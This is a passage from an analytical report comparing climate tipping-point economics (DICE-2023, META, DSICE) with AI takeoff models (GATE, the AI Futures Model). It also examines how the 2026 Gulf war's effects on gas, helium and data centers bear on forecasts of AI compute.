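Dietz and colleagues also varied the emission path, discount rate, risk aversion and scenarios for individual tipping points together, in 32,000 runs. Across these runs, tipping points raise the expected SCC by 42.8 percent, with a 95 percent range from −0.3 to +186 percent. In roughly a tenth of the runs, they at least double the SCC. Risk aversion magnifies the effect of the worst runs. Raising the risk aversion parameter from 1.5 to 2 moved the expected increase from 24.5 to 58.2 percent, while the median increase was still only 22 percent.

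Tipping points also make future consumption less predictable. They raise the coefficient of variation of consumption per person (the standard deviation divided by the mean) by 79 percent in 2050 and 34 percent in 2100. The uncertainty they add therefore matters most in the next few decades, well before most of the physical change is complete.

### Damage to the level of income or to its growth

A hot year might reduce a country's income only in that year, or it might leave the country permanently poorer, for example because people invest less. Economists disagree about which is closer to the truth. META covers both possibilities with a parameter φ (unrelated to the φ in DICE), which sets the starting point for each year's income:

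ȳ = φ·y_EX + (1 − φ)·y

Here y_EX is last year's income in a scenario without climate damage, y is last year's actual income after damage, and ȳ is the income on which this year's damage acts. If φ is 1, each year starts from the undamaged income, so past losses have no effect. If φ is 0, each year starts from the damaged income, so all past losses carry over.

Suppose that damage takes 1 percent of income every year. The formula then gives the following gap between actual income and income without climate damage:

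| φ | Gap after 10 years | Gap after 50 years | Gap after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (level only) | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.1 | 6.3% | 9.1% | 9.2% |
| 0 (growth only) | 9.6% | 39.5% | 63.4% |

The gap levels off at about 1 percent divided by φ when φ is well above zero, but it keeps growing when φ is zero. This explains why Dietz and colleagues found that φ made little difference to the effect of tipping points over most of its range but a dramatic difference at the bottom. With pure growth damage, the SCC rises to thousands of dollars even without tipping points, and tipping points add a further 87 percent, because each year's additional loss lowers income in every later year. Dietz and colleagues set φ to 0.5, the midpoint, in their main case because they considered the evidence too tentative to favor either side.

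Losing AI chips would probably work more like growth damage. In Ord's equation, a year with less computing brings less progress, so AI efficiency stays behind the path it would have followed, even after the compute stock recovers.

### The dispute over 1.4 percent

Dietz and colleagues fitted a curve to the combined losses so that other modellers could add it to simpler models. On this curve, tipping points reduce world consumption per person by about 1 percent at 3 °C of warming and 1.4 percent at 6 °C. *Estimates of economic and environmental damages from tipping points cannot be reconciled*, a 2022 letter by Keen, Lenton and colleagues, calls the second figure "inconceivable". The Earth was last 6 °C warmer about 40 million years ago, and by the time warming reached that level again, tipping would have destroyed critical parts of the present climate. Timothy Lenton, a climate scientist,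 had worked on the 2015 and 2016 DSICE articles.

Keen and colleagues also criticize specific inputs. The module for the Atlantic circulation comes from a study in which losing the circulation raises world output, although other research predicts a catastrophic decline in food production. They also object to the function that Dietz and colleagues used to test the effect of losses outside the market, such as harm to ecosystems. This function, from an older model called MERGE, assumes a 2 percent loss at 2.5 °C. According to Keen and colleagues, the 2 percent came from government spending on the environment in the mid-1990s, when warming was only 0.5 °C. If the function assumed the 2 percent loss at 0.5 °C, it would reach total loss at about 3.5 °C instead of nearly 18 °C.

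Dietz, Rising and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Keen et al*, answer that the 1.4 percent is only what tipping points add to the much larger damage from ordinary warming. They left the MERGE function out of most of their analysis, and including it raises the effect of tipping points only from 24.5 to 26.9 percent. They also say the proposed correction would make sense only if all American environmental rules in the 1990s had been about climate change.

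Wagner, a co-author, goes further in a social-media post, arguing that the damage estimates they used imply output has already fallen by about half at 5 °C, so tipping points have little left to destroy. This explanation fits pure growth damage better than the main case, where φ is 0.5 and income would stay at half its normal level only if damage took about a third of income every year. Dietz and colleagues say in their reply that the latest evidence does not support pure growth damage.

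The two sides are closer on the main issue than the tone of the letter suggests. Dietz and colleagues had already said their estimates were probably too low, because the literature leaves out some tipping points, some links between them and many kinds of harm. Keen and colleagues show that the result at 6 °C is hard to believe, but they don't estimate the cost of tipping themselves. The case for treating the estimates as lower bounds is strong for the Atlantic circulation and the Amazon, where META counts only one effect of a complex event. It is weaker for the total, because the largest item in the table may be too high.

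### Later findings on methane hydrates

*Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points* (Armstrong McKay, Staal and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the evidence for every proposed tipping point. To qualify as a tipping point, a change must keep itself going once warming has passed some threshold. Methane hydrates do not meet this condition. Individual deposits may break down suddenly, but they do so at different temperatures, so the total release remains roughly proportional to the warming. Armstrong McKay and colleagues classify methane hydrates and Arctic summer sea ice as threshold-free feedbacks, and the Indian monsoon as uncertain. They also consider El Niño, one of the five events in DSICE, an unlikely tipping point.

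The separate effects in META add up to the total, so the effect of methane hydrates can be subtracted. The remaining tipping points raise the SCC by an estimated 11.4 percent, to about $58. Removing the monsoon and sea-ice modules as well changes the increase only slightly, to 11.8 percent, because their effects nearly cancel.

Setting the contribution of hydrates to zero goes somewhat too far, because a feedback without a threshold still releases methane, and Dietz and colleagues deliberately defined tipping broadly to include gradual changes. But the new classification removes the main reason to expect a large, sudden release. Their estimate was also already sensitive to how much methane escapes, with hydrates raising the expected SCC by anywhere from 4.1 to 49.2 percent.

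Other revisions raise the total. Armstrong McKay and colleagues divide permafrost thaw into three parts. Gradual thaw has no threshold. Abrupt thaw, in which slopes slump and lakes form, starts at about 1.5 °C and adds roughly 50% to the carbon released by gradual thaw. A full collapse, at about 4 °C, might add 0.2 to 0.4 °C of warming, though they have low confidence in this estimate. Dietz and colleagues describe the permafrost process they model as gradual. Armstrong McKay and colleagues also put the threshold for the West Antarctic ice sheet at about 1.5 °C, down from 3.5 to 5.5 °C in a 2008 review. But the ice sheet would take about 2,000 years to collapse, so discounting removes most of the effect on today's SCC.

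### Later findings on the Atlantic circulation

The sign of the Atlantic result has become less certain. The circulation carries carbon-rich surface water into the deep ocean, so when it weakens, more carbon dioxide stays in the air. Schaumann and Alastrué de Asenjo (2025), in *Weakening AMOC reduces ocean carbon uptake*, measured this effect by adding fresh water to the North Atlantic in a detailed climate model. They then added the effect to META and made the circulation weaken gradually, by 20 to 50 percent by 2100, instead of tipping at random.

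The ocean absorbs 4 to 12 billion fewer tons of carbon by 2100, around one year of fossil-fuel emissions. This raises the SCC by 0.5 to 1.6 percent, which roughly cancels the benefit from cooling. Making this correction and removing hydrates would put the total effect of tipping points at about 12 to 13 percent, half the original figure. This estimate is rough because the two studies model the weakening differently, and it still leaves out changes in rainfall and sea level.

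Hansen, Alastrué de Asenjo and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the effect of AMOC-induced temperature patterns*, re-examined the cooling after correcting for some weakening of the circulation already included in META's temperature patterns. The cooling still lowers the SCC, but only because the world as a whole becomes cooler, while the differences in temperature change between countries raise the SCC. The earlier explanation, that tipping helps because it cools countries such as those in northwestern Europe, therefore needs revision.

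Scientists are also uncertain how much warming would make the Atlantic circulation collapse. Armstrong McKay and colleagues put the threshold at 4 °C, with a range from 1.4 to 8 °C. Van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra (2026), in *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change*, question whether a temperature threshold alone can predict a collapse. In their climate model, the circulation remained stable up to 5.5 °C of warming when carbon dioxide rose slowly, by 0.5 parts per million a year, but collapsed at about 2 °C when it rose faster.

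None of the earlier hazard formulas makes fast warming more dangerous. In Lemoine and Traeger's model the speed of warming makes no difference, and in DSICE slow warming is riskier. To include the result from van Westen and colleagues, a modeller would have to make the hazard depend on the rate of change as well as the temperature.

*Constructing efficient score functions for rare event simulation in high-dimensional ocean-climate models* (2026) discusses an experiment in which two of ten runs of the same climate model ended in a lasting collapse, purely because of natural variability. This suggests a 20 percent probability of collapse, but with only ten runs the 95 percent confidence interval is about 3 to 56 percent. The result supports the view behind DSICE that tipping can be random even when the emissions path is known.

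Observations do not yet narrow the range. *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 61 experts, who broadly agreed that the circulation will weaken, but that about twenty years of direct measurements are too few to separate human influence from natural swings. They considered statistical early warning signals unfit for real-world use, partly because of false alarms. Armstrong McKay and colleagues had cited such signals as consistent with a loss of stability. The experts also judged the evidence for total collapses in the distant past to be weaker than scientists once thought.

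### Tipping points in DICE-2023

Despite these doubts, DICE, the best-known climate-economy model, already includes results from META. Barrage and Nordhaus took the 1 percent loss at 3 °C from Dietz and colleagues and assumed that it rises with the square of temperature, like the rest of the damage in DICE. Dietz and colleagues fitted a curve with a different shape, and the next table compares the two. The 1.5 °C figure in the middle column is read from a quadratic curve drawn through zero and the two published values.

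| Warming | Loss from tipping, Dietz and colleagues | Loss from tipping, DICE-2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 °C | about 0.6% | 0.25% |
| 3 °C | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 6 °C | 1.4% | 4.0% |

DICE therefore has less damage from tipping at low temperatures and more at high ones. Keen and colleagues might find 4 percent at 6 °C a little easier to believe, but that figure is based on the choice of a quadratic curve, not on evidence about tipping. Barrage and Nordhaus also calibrated the curve only for 1 to 4 °C.

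The shape of the curve also affects the SCC, which depends on the damage from a little more warming. At 3 °C, tipping damage rises by about 0.7 percent of output per degree in DICE, compared with 0.2 percent on the flatter curve. In DICE, tipping makes up 1.0 of the 3.12 percentage points of damage at 3 °C and the same share at every other temperature. If the SCC is roughly proportional to damage, tipping points raise it by about 47 percent, nearly twice the increase in META's main case.

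A smooth addition to damage is also reversible. If the world in DICE warms to 3 °C and later cools to 2 °C, the loss from tipping immediately shrinks from 1 percent to 0.44 percent. In an event module, cooling would not undo a collapse that had already begun. Barrage and Nordhaus acknowledge part of this problem, noting that their function captures the effect of prolonged warming on sea level only indirectly, if at all.

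Dietz and colleagues estimate that emissions which would cause 2 °C of warming without tipping points cause 2.3 °C with them, with much of the extra warming coming from methane hydrates. The addition to DICE includes the cost of this extra warming but doesn't change the model's temperature. A policy that meets a 2 °C limit in DICE might therefore exceed it in META.

The smooth addition also removes the risk, because the one run in ten in which tipping doubles the SCC affects only the average of 1 percent. DICE does adjust its discount rate for risk, but on the assumption that returns on investments in cutting emissions partly rise and fall with the wider economy, which makes those investments less valuable. Protection against a tipping event is most valuable when the event has made people poorer, so modelling tipping as explicit random events would push the adjustment the other way. *CO2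 as a Risky Asset*, a carbon-pricing study that Wagner co-wrote, keeps the probabilities from Dietz and colleagues' work instead of reducing them to a single curve.

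## GATE and the AI Futures Model: takeoff without interruptions

DICE-2023 represents tipping points only as an average loss. The larger models of AI takeoff include no comparable loss of computing hardware. Neither GATE (the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model) nor the AI Futures Model, which its developers revised several times in 2026, contains an event that removes chips.

### From investment to automation in GATE

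Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, built GATE from three modules. The first turns spending into effective compute. With Q for the compute stock, H for the computing power that a dollar buys and I for investment in new hardware,

dQ/dt = I·H − δQ

The depreciation rate δ is about 30 percent a year, because chips fail or become obsolete. Effective compute is Q times software efficiency, so better software makes every existing chip more useful, whereas better hardware only helps new purchases. Hardware and software both improve with research spending, through equations of the same type as Ord's.

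Fast expansion costs extra, since suppliers of chips and equipment cannot grow overnight. If x is the hardware added in a year as a share of the existing stock, each dollar's worth of hardware costs

[(1 + ax)^χ − 1] / (χax) dollars

where a and χ set how severe these adjustment costs are. Epoch AI considers values of χ above 2. Take a = 1 year and χ = 3 as an illustration. Replacing the 30 percent of chips that wear out each year then costs $1.33 per dollar's worth. Adding as much hardware as already exists costs $2.33, and adding three times as much costs $7.

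Although this formula was not designed for shocks, it implies that rebuilding after one would be expensive, even if every chip plant were intact. If half of all chips vanished, a purchase that used to equal the existing stock would equal twice the remaining stock, and its price would rise from $2.33 to $4.33 per dollar's worth of chips. GATE has no separate stock of chip plants, so it cannot represent the loss of plants separately from the loss of the data centers they supply. Epoch AI notes that a new plant takes 1.6 to 2.2 years from construction to production, but this delay enters the model only as a higher cost.

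The second module converts effective compute into automation. Below a certain level of compute, AI can do only the share of work tasks it does at the start, f₀. Above that level the share rises with the logarithm of compute until AI can do everything:

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) · [1 − log₁₀(C*/C) / Δ]

C* is the compute needed for full automation, and Δ is the number of tenfold increases in compute between the first significant automation and the last. If Δ is 4, each tenfold increase automates a quarter of the tasks that humans did at the start. C depends mostly on the largest training run, but running a trained system for longer can partly make up for less training. In Epoch AI's example, using 100 times more compute per task has the same effect as 10 times more training.

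The third module models the whole economy. AI systems and people both work on the automated tasks, and people do the rest. Their combined labor, ordinary capital and a fixed factor such as land produce output. The tasks complement one another, so the ones that only people can do limit total output. A social planner divides output among consumption, chips, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital to maximize the welfare of a representative household. More output pays for more chips, which automate more tasks and raise output further.

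### GATE beside DICE

The two models match almost part for part:

| | DICE | GATE |
|---|---|---|
| What builds up outside the ordinary economy | Carbon, then heat | Chips, better hardware and software, larger training runs |
| How the economy drives it | Emissions per unit of output | Investment in chips and research |
| How it acts on the economy | Damage that rises with the square of warming | Automation that rises with the logarithm of compute |
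| Direction of the loop | Dampening | Amplifying |
| What slows it | Heat takes time to build up | Adjustment costs |
| What the planner chooses | Saving and emission cuts | Saving, and how to divide investment |
| What the planner knows | The whole future | The whole future, unless the user adds uncertainty |

The perfect foresight in the last row would distort the results if a user added a shock by hand. If the user halved the compute stock in 2029, for example, the planner would know about the loss from the first year and put off buying chips that were about to disappear. The run would show how people prepare for a war when they know its date, but real planners wouldn't know it.

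Including shocks only as an average loss, as DICE-2023 does for tipping points, would barely change the forecast. If a war had a 3 percent chance of occurring each year (an invented figure, as before) and would destroy half of all chips, annual depreciation would rise only from 30 to 31.5 percent.

Epoch AI chose a planner to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how AI companies compete, and considers the planner's path a possible forecast if the main markets turn out to be competitive. Its list of the model's other limitations covers data, rivalry between companies, retraining of workers, new kinds of work, technical progress outside AI, and regulation that might keep AI out of some occupations. The list does not include war, blockade or the loss of existing hardware. The nearest item is a plan to model electricity and chip manufacturing as separate constraints, which would limit how fast computing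 grows but not make it shrink. GATE has a ceiling for the heat that computers give off, which Epoch AI derived from 1 percent of the solar energy the Earth receives. A chip shortage seems likely to limit computing well before that ceiling does.

### What GATE's planner can be uncertain about

An optional add-on removes part of the planner's foresight. It works as follows:

1. The user writes down several possible automation curves. One reaches full automation. The others follow it up to some point and then go flat, so that more compute automates nothing further.
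2. The user gives each curve a probability, which represents what the planner believes at the start.
3. The planner chooses investment to maximize expected welfare over all the curves.
4. As training runs grow, the planner sees how many tasks AI can do. Once automation has passed the point where a curve goes flat, the planner discards that curve.
5. The planner divides each remaining probability by their sum, so that they again add up to 1, and chooses investment anew.

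For example, suppose the planner starts with a 20 percent belief that automation stops at 40 percent of tasks, a 30 percent belief that it stops at 70 percent, and a 50 percent belief that it never stops. When AI passes 40 percent, the planner rules out the first possibility, and the other two beliefs rise to 37.5 and 62.5 percent. When AI passes 70 percent, the planner becomes certain of full automation.

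The chance that automation stalls is 20 percent at the first possible stopping point and, if AI passes that point, 37.5 percent at the second. This is the same kind of learning as in Lemoine and Traeger's unknown-threshold model. There is no further risk of a stall once training stops.

Crossing the threshold in Lemoine and Traeger's model makes the climate permanently more dangerous, whereas reaching a plateau in GATE would only deprive the planner of the expected return on further investment. Existing chips would still work, and AI could still do every task it already did. Even that loss never occurs in a simulation, because Epoch AI keeps the assumption that the true curve reaches full automation. The planner still invests more cautiously because it considers a plateau possible.

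### The stages of the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model follows a leading AI company's software research through three stages and includes no planner or wider economy. The first stage ends with an automated coder, an AI that can replace the company's whole programming staff. The second ends when AI also matches the best human researcher in research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. In the third, AI improves itself until it reaches superintelligence. The AI Futures Project defines this as being ahead of the best humans, at nearly every mental task, by twice the distance between the best humans and the typical professional.

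The original version estimated when the first stage would arrive using METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task that AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The modellers guessed the horizon an automated coder would need and extended the trend to that point. They then adjusted for research speeding up as AI takes over more of the work, and for computing and staff growing more slowly as companies run into limits on chips, money, recruits and energy.

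These limits are gradual. The AI Futures Project now projects slower growth in the leading company's computing and staff than it did before, which by itself delays full coding automation by about a year. Accounting for the computing that experiments need delays it by roughly another year. In August 2026, Brendan Halstead, one of the modellers, noted that nobody had updated the input series since December 2025, so they predate the 2026 war in the Gulf. He was concerned instead that they might be too low, given how much companies were spending.

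Like METR's simplified version, the model runs many times with randomly drawn parameters (Monte Carlo simulation). The results range from a takeoff that lasts months to one that stalls until more computing power arrives. In 38 percent of the December 2025 runs, better research taste alone would make each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last. In the median run, each doubling would take 20 percent longer than the one before. The slower runs therefore depend more on growing computing power, and an interruption would set them back more, but computing power keeps growing in all of them.

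### Adjustments by judgment

The modellers adjust the model's output to reach their final views. In December 2025, Eli Lifland moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because the model might contain unknown mistakes and data might run short. He also moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. Daniel Kokotajlo kept the model's median and widened the spread in both directions.

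By April 2026, faster progress in coding had brought Kokotajlo's median forward to mid-2028 and Lifland's to mid-2030, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The reasons were new METR data and the performance of recent models, not chip supply.

The latest revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), was published in August. It adds two other ways to date the automated coder, one of which uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. A simplified version of this method starts from Kokotajlo's estimates that uplift is now 2, that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date around May 2028. This calculation assumes that the trend holds in every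 month until then.

Halstead's adjustments look more like modelling random events, but each draw applies to a whole run, so neither works like a hazard, which could strike in any year. To allow for unknown delays in the research process, he sets a minimum takeoff length of six months in a randomly chosen quarter of the runs. To allow for AI speeding up chip production, he also gives each run a maximum length of two, five or ten years, or no maximum, with equal probability. Three quarters of the runs therefore have a maximum that holds even if chip factories are disrupted.

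Lifland and colleagues also now specify that their forecasts apply only if progress goes "as fast as is technically feasible". Their supplementary materials had implied an allowance for slowdowns with non-technical causes, but they write that they had not thought much about it in practice, and some of them had been assuming the opposite. They have edited the supplements to match the new condition. The condition excludes government intervention, which is the example they give, and would also exclude a blockade.

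Since August, the model has explicitly simulated the leading company's training run, so that it can estimate the effect of policies that reduce the computing available for AI. This also makes it easier to add a shock such as a missile strike, which would reduce that computing without warning.

### Capability growth when computing slows down

How much would slower growth in computing matter? Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive a simple rule: if computing grows half as fast, METR's time horizon grows half as fast. They begin with two equations:

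Y = F(AC)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is the computing used for training, E is the computing used for experiments, and A is the efficiency of the algorithms. The second equation is Ord's without research labor, so experiments are the only input. When E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of E. Both sources of progress then grow at rates proportional to the growth rate of computing. The horizon and computing have each grown at a steady rate since about 2019, so the function F must be a power law, and the horizon's growth rate is also proportional to that of computing.

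The derivation rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. The rule fails if AI labor can replace experiments, and Whitfill and colleagues say the rule holds at most until such an explosion begins. With human researchers added, halving the growth of computing lowers the growth of the horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50.

As a test, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms. Plotted on logarithmic scales, horizon against training compute was close to a straight line, and a single slope explained 91 percent of the variation within each family. The line flattened somewhat at the top, and they do not consider two families decisive.

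They then applied the rule to OpenAI's spending plans, in which growth slows from about 2028. An AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and one that completes them 80 percent of the time arrives seven years later than on the simple trend. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them falls in the years of slower growth. If the flattening in the data is real, the delays are even longer.

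No such slowdown has appeared yet in the industry as a whole. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of newly sold AI chips had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. This doesn't contradict the forecast, which covers 2028 and later.

The rule cannot describe a sudden loss of computing. If half of the computing disappeared overnight, the rule would make the algorithms worse overnight too, as if researchers had forgotten what they knew. The equation for dA/dt avoids this mistake because a loss of computing slows progress but never reverses it. Suppose a company's computing doubles every nine months, half of it vanishes, and growth then resumes at the old rate. From then on, the company's computing is nine months behind where it would have been. Its algorithms are at first less than nine months behind, but this advantage fades and the total delay approaches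 nine months.

Nine months is short compared with the delays of four and seven years that a lasting slowdown causes in the same model. A war that destroyed half of the world's AI chips but left the factories running might therefore delay AI less than one that destroyed no chips but cut the growth of supply for a decade. Losing the chips would be a passing shock in the terms used for climate models, while the slower growth in supply would be a regime shift.

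### Growth models where AI is the hazard

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) does include a state-dependent hazard in a model of AI and growth. In the model, faster growth under advanced AI raises the yearly risk of human extinction unless someone works to reduce it. One version makes the hazard proportional to the logarithm of consumption, so it rises linearly when consumption grows exponentially.

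Suppose the yearly hazard of extinction starts at zero and rises by 1 percentage point for each unit increase in log consumption. If consumption grows at 3 percent a year, the cumulative hazard after ten years is 0.015 and the chance of extinction is 1.5 percent. If AI raises growth to 30 percent a year, the cumulative hazard over the same period is 0.15 and the chance is 14 percent.

Another version lets the hazard approach an upper limit as consumption rises. The limit a social planner would accept depends mainly on risk aversion. When the risk-aversion parameter is above 1, extra consumption can add only a limited amount of welfare, so almost no amount of growth justifies a noticeable risk of losing everything. At 1 or below, the planner tolerates much more risk, and the amount depends on how much AI speeds up growth.

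If a war causes a loss of chips, research continues with fewer machines, people rebuild, and another company or country may take the lead. A model of such a shock therefore needs a second set of rules for the period after the event, as in DSICE. Extinction and the catastrophe in Gan's model of racing laboratories are absorbing states with nothing after them, so modelling them requires no such rules, and prevention is the only useful response.

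### Should a takeoff forecast include shocks?

Lifland and colleagues argue that a forecast under a stated condition is more informative than an attempt to weigh every possible slowdown. Their argument has considerable merit, because whether AI can automate AI research is a technical question, and a forecaster who knows a lot about it may know nothing about blockades. Epoch AI likewise describes GATE's results as conditional forecasts, not its own predictions. It recommends the model for the general pattern of automation and trusts the exact figures much less.

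Leaving out interruptions is also easier to defend because other uncertainties are larger. In December 2025, Kokotajlo found that replacing an accelerating trend in METR's time horizon with a plain exponential delayed the forecast arrival of the automated coder by five years, to 2034. By comparison, a hazard of 3 percent a year over three years, with a two-year delay if the event happens, adds only two months to the average date. Someone who only wants a central estimate would gain more from better data on time horizons than from a model of war.

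But events that are unlikely in any one month become likely over many months, as Lifland himself points out in AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of an AI safety podcast. He was discussing AI 2027, the scenario that he, Kokotajlo and others published in 2025. If an extreme event has a 3 percent chance of happening each month, a writer who always picks the likelier outcome for the month will never include it, and the story ends up too normal. The chance of getting through five years without such an event is only 16 percent. Lifland thinks the scenario probably should have contained more extreme events, although critics would then have attacked each one as far-fetched.

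The same group includes interruptions in its tabletop exercises but not in its numerical model. According to AI 2027, cyberattacks occur in every exercise, Taiwan is sometimes invaded, and a few games end in a world war.

Multiplying a conditional forecast by the chance of no interruption doesn't fully correct it, because slow takeoffs are exposed to interruptions for longer. Suppose half of a model's runs take three years, half take ten, and every run has a 3 percent chance of interruption per year. Interruptions then occur in 9 percent of the fast runs and 26 percent of the slow ones. The slow runs account for three quarters of the interruptions, and 55 percent of the uninterrupted runs are fast, rather than 50 percent. Correcting for this requires the length of every run, and is harder if the chance of interruption depends on how capable AI has become.

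Widening a forecast's spread by judgment is a weak substitute for modelling shocks. Lifland's 90th percentile of 2085 is late enough to allow for a war, but it allows equally for a programming error or a shortage of data. It doesn't show when chips would become scarce or what AI companies would do afterward.

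## The 2026 Gulf war and a possible Taiwan war: how compute can be lost

The United States and Israel attacked Iran at the end of February 2026. Iran fired missiles and drones at neighboring states that host American forces, and shipping mostly stopped through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. The world's advanced chip plants are far from the strait, so the war could affect AI only through gas, helium, data centers or money. A war over Taiwan would hit the chip plants directly.

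### What Epoch AI expected in April

Six weeks into the war, Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) went through these channels, assuming that the strait would stay closed for many more months:

| Part of the supply chain | How the war could disrupt it | Risk of disruption | Importance to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip plants in Asia | Energy, helium | Low | Critically high |
| Data centers in the US | Energy | Low | High |
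| Data centers in Europe and the rest of Asia | Energy | Medium | Medium |
| Data centers in the Gulf | Attacks, political risk | Medium to high | Medium |
| Investment from the Gulf | Lost oil and gas revenue, caution | High | Medium to high |

Taiwan, South Korea and Japan generate 30 to 40 percent of their electricity from gas. The closure removed about a fifth of the world's supply of liquefied natural gas, the form in which gas is shipped, and by April prices in Europe and Asia had risen about 70 percent. But TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, spent only about $3 billion on electricity in 2024, under 3 percent of its revenue, and its operating margin is above 50 percent. It would still make a profit if power prices rose tenfold, because electricity would take less than 30 percent of revenue. If power ran short, Epoch AI expected governments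 to cut off other industrial customers first.

Finished data centers would also keep running. Electricity for one Nvidia H100, an AI chip, costs about $1,000 a year, while the chip rents for more than $15,000. Planned data centers in Europe and Asia were more exposed, because a 10 to 20 percent rise in total costs could stop the weaker projects. American gas prices hardly moved because the country's export terminals were already at full capacity, so foreign buyers could not buy more of its gas.

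Helium cools silicon wafers during manufacturing, and the Gulf supplied about a third of the world's helium. Chipmakers use 24 percent of the world's supply, by one estimate that Epoch AI cites. If the Gulf's share were lost and not replaced, chipmakers could still get all they needed as long as everyone else cut their use by about 44 percent. Epoch AI thought makers of AI chips were the buyers least likely to face a shortage, because their profits let them outbid hospitals and laboratories.

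In the Gulf itself, Iran had already hit Oracle and Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers, though not ones that ran AI. It had also threatened Stargate UAE, a very large AI data center under construction near Abu Dhabi for OpenAI. Epoch AI thought losing Gulf money might matter more than losing data centers, but that money came to tens of billions of dollars a year, while the industry's total capital spending was heading for more than $1 trillion.

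### Gas, helium and chips since April

The assumption of a long closure largely came true. A two-week ceasefire in April did not restore normal traffic. Arab News' *Strait of Hormuz reopens* (2026) reported a reopening at the start of July, after more than 100 days of disruption. Elimam and Abouhassira's *Tanker traffic slows in Strait of Hormuz after US and Iran clashes* (2026) reported that tankers were holding back again by 10 July after new clashes. In late August, Fortune's *Six months into the Iran war, Hormuz is still shut* (2026) described the strait as closed.

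Later traffic is hard to measure. On 22 October hormuz.now's ship-tracking page, *Is the Strait of Hormuz Open?* (2026), counted about 3 crossings a day, compared with 85 before the war. It counted only ships that broadcast their position, and most ships loading Qatari gas or passing through the strait did not. gCaptain's *Qatar LNG Loadings Pick Up to Around Half of Pre-War Levels* (2026), published on 10 November, is better evidence. On 2 December Ship & Bunker's *Oil Gains As Iran Sabre-Rattling Intensifies But Hormuz Flows Remain Intact* (2026) described Gulf shipping as largely recovered, although mines had hit five tankers in two days.

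European gas prices rose further after April and were still more than double their pre-war level in November, gCaptain reports. This increase was far smaller than the tenfold rise in power prices that might have threatened chip plants. TSMC's third-quarter profit was the highest in its history, which Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes to demand for AI. Its gross margin slipped because of the cost of a new manufacturing process, not energy. TSMC also raised its forecast of 2026 revenue growth from just over 40 percent to about 44 percent, as 张 reports in *台积电法说会*, an account of the company's October earnings call.

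Helium came closer to causing trouble. Taiwan's chipmakers bought nearly 88 percent of their imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 percent four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). Then China temporarily banned exports as well. In June the head of Intel had called helium an overlooked bottleneck (Zafar, 2026, *Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan Warned Helium Could Choke AI Chips in June*).

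People in the trade estimated in July that the spot price of helium had at least doubled since March, according to 李's *霍尔木兹风险蔓延*, a Chinese report on the wider effects of the Hormuz closure. DIGITIMES's *China moves to build helium reserve* (2026) reports that Japan's largest gas supplier raised its prices by more than 30 percent on average. Chipmakers drew on their stocks and found other sellers, and by July the United States had become the main source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to Wang's *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (2026).

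About 30 percent of the world's helium supply was still missing in November, according to Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026). One of the three helium suppliers of Polar Semiconductor, a Minnesota chipmaker, was rationing its customers. But a chemist Marketplace interviewed had not heard of any plants shutting down.

Another problem, missing from Epoch AI's list, was a shortage of the very pure carbon dioxide that chip plants need. It arose because South Korean refineries processed less crude oil, as Mujtaba (2026) describes in *CO2 Shortage Threatens Advanced Semiconductor Supply*. Epoch AI had warned that it might have overlooked something like this, and had argued that the economics of chipmaking would protect the supply of other inputs too.

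Epoch AI was therefore right about the chip plants, and its reasons were sound. Revenue is an imperfect measure of chip output, since a shortage can raise prices, but a company would hardly have raised its growth forecast if its plants stood idle for lack of gas. The effect on planned data centers in Europe and Asia is harder to judge, because companies rarely announce that they have decided against a project.

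### Damaged and postponed data centers in the Gulf

Iranian attacks in March damaged two AWS data centers in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain (The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). More than six months later, one facility in Abu Dhabi and the one in Bahrain were still mostly offline, and Amazon had given no date for finishing repairs (MSN, *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone*, 2026). Customers had to move their data to other regions. A modeller who assumes a damaged site comes back within weeks would be too optimistic.

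The UAE had planned a single 26-square-kilometer campus with 5 gigawatts of power, with Stargate UAE as the first gigawatt. In April Iran's armed forces released a video purportedly showing its location, which was not public, and two people familiar with the project later confirmed the location to reporters. The government now seems likely to spread most of the campus across the country, and is considering air defenses and underground halls. Unnamed sources described these changes, and G42, the Emirati company in charge, says that work is going as planned. According to MSN, OpenAI had still not signed a lease in September.

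These losses are small compared with the world total. Epoch AI doubted that the Gulf would ever have hosted more than about 10 percent of the world's AI data centers. If the compute stock grows 2.5-fold a year, roughly the recent pace of chip sales, losing a tenth of it sets it back about six weeks.

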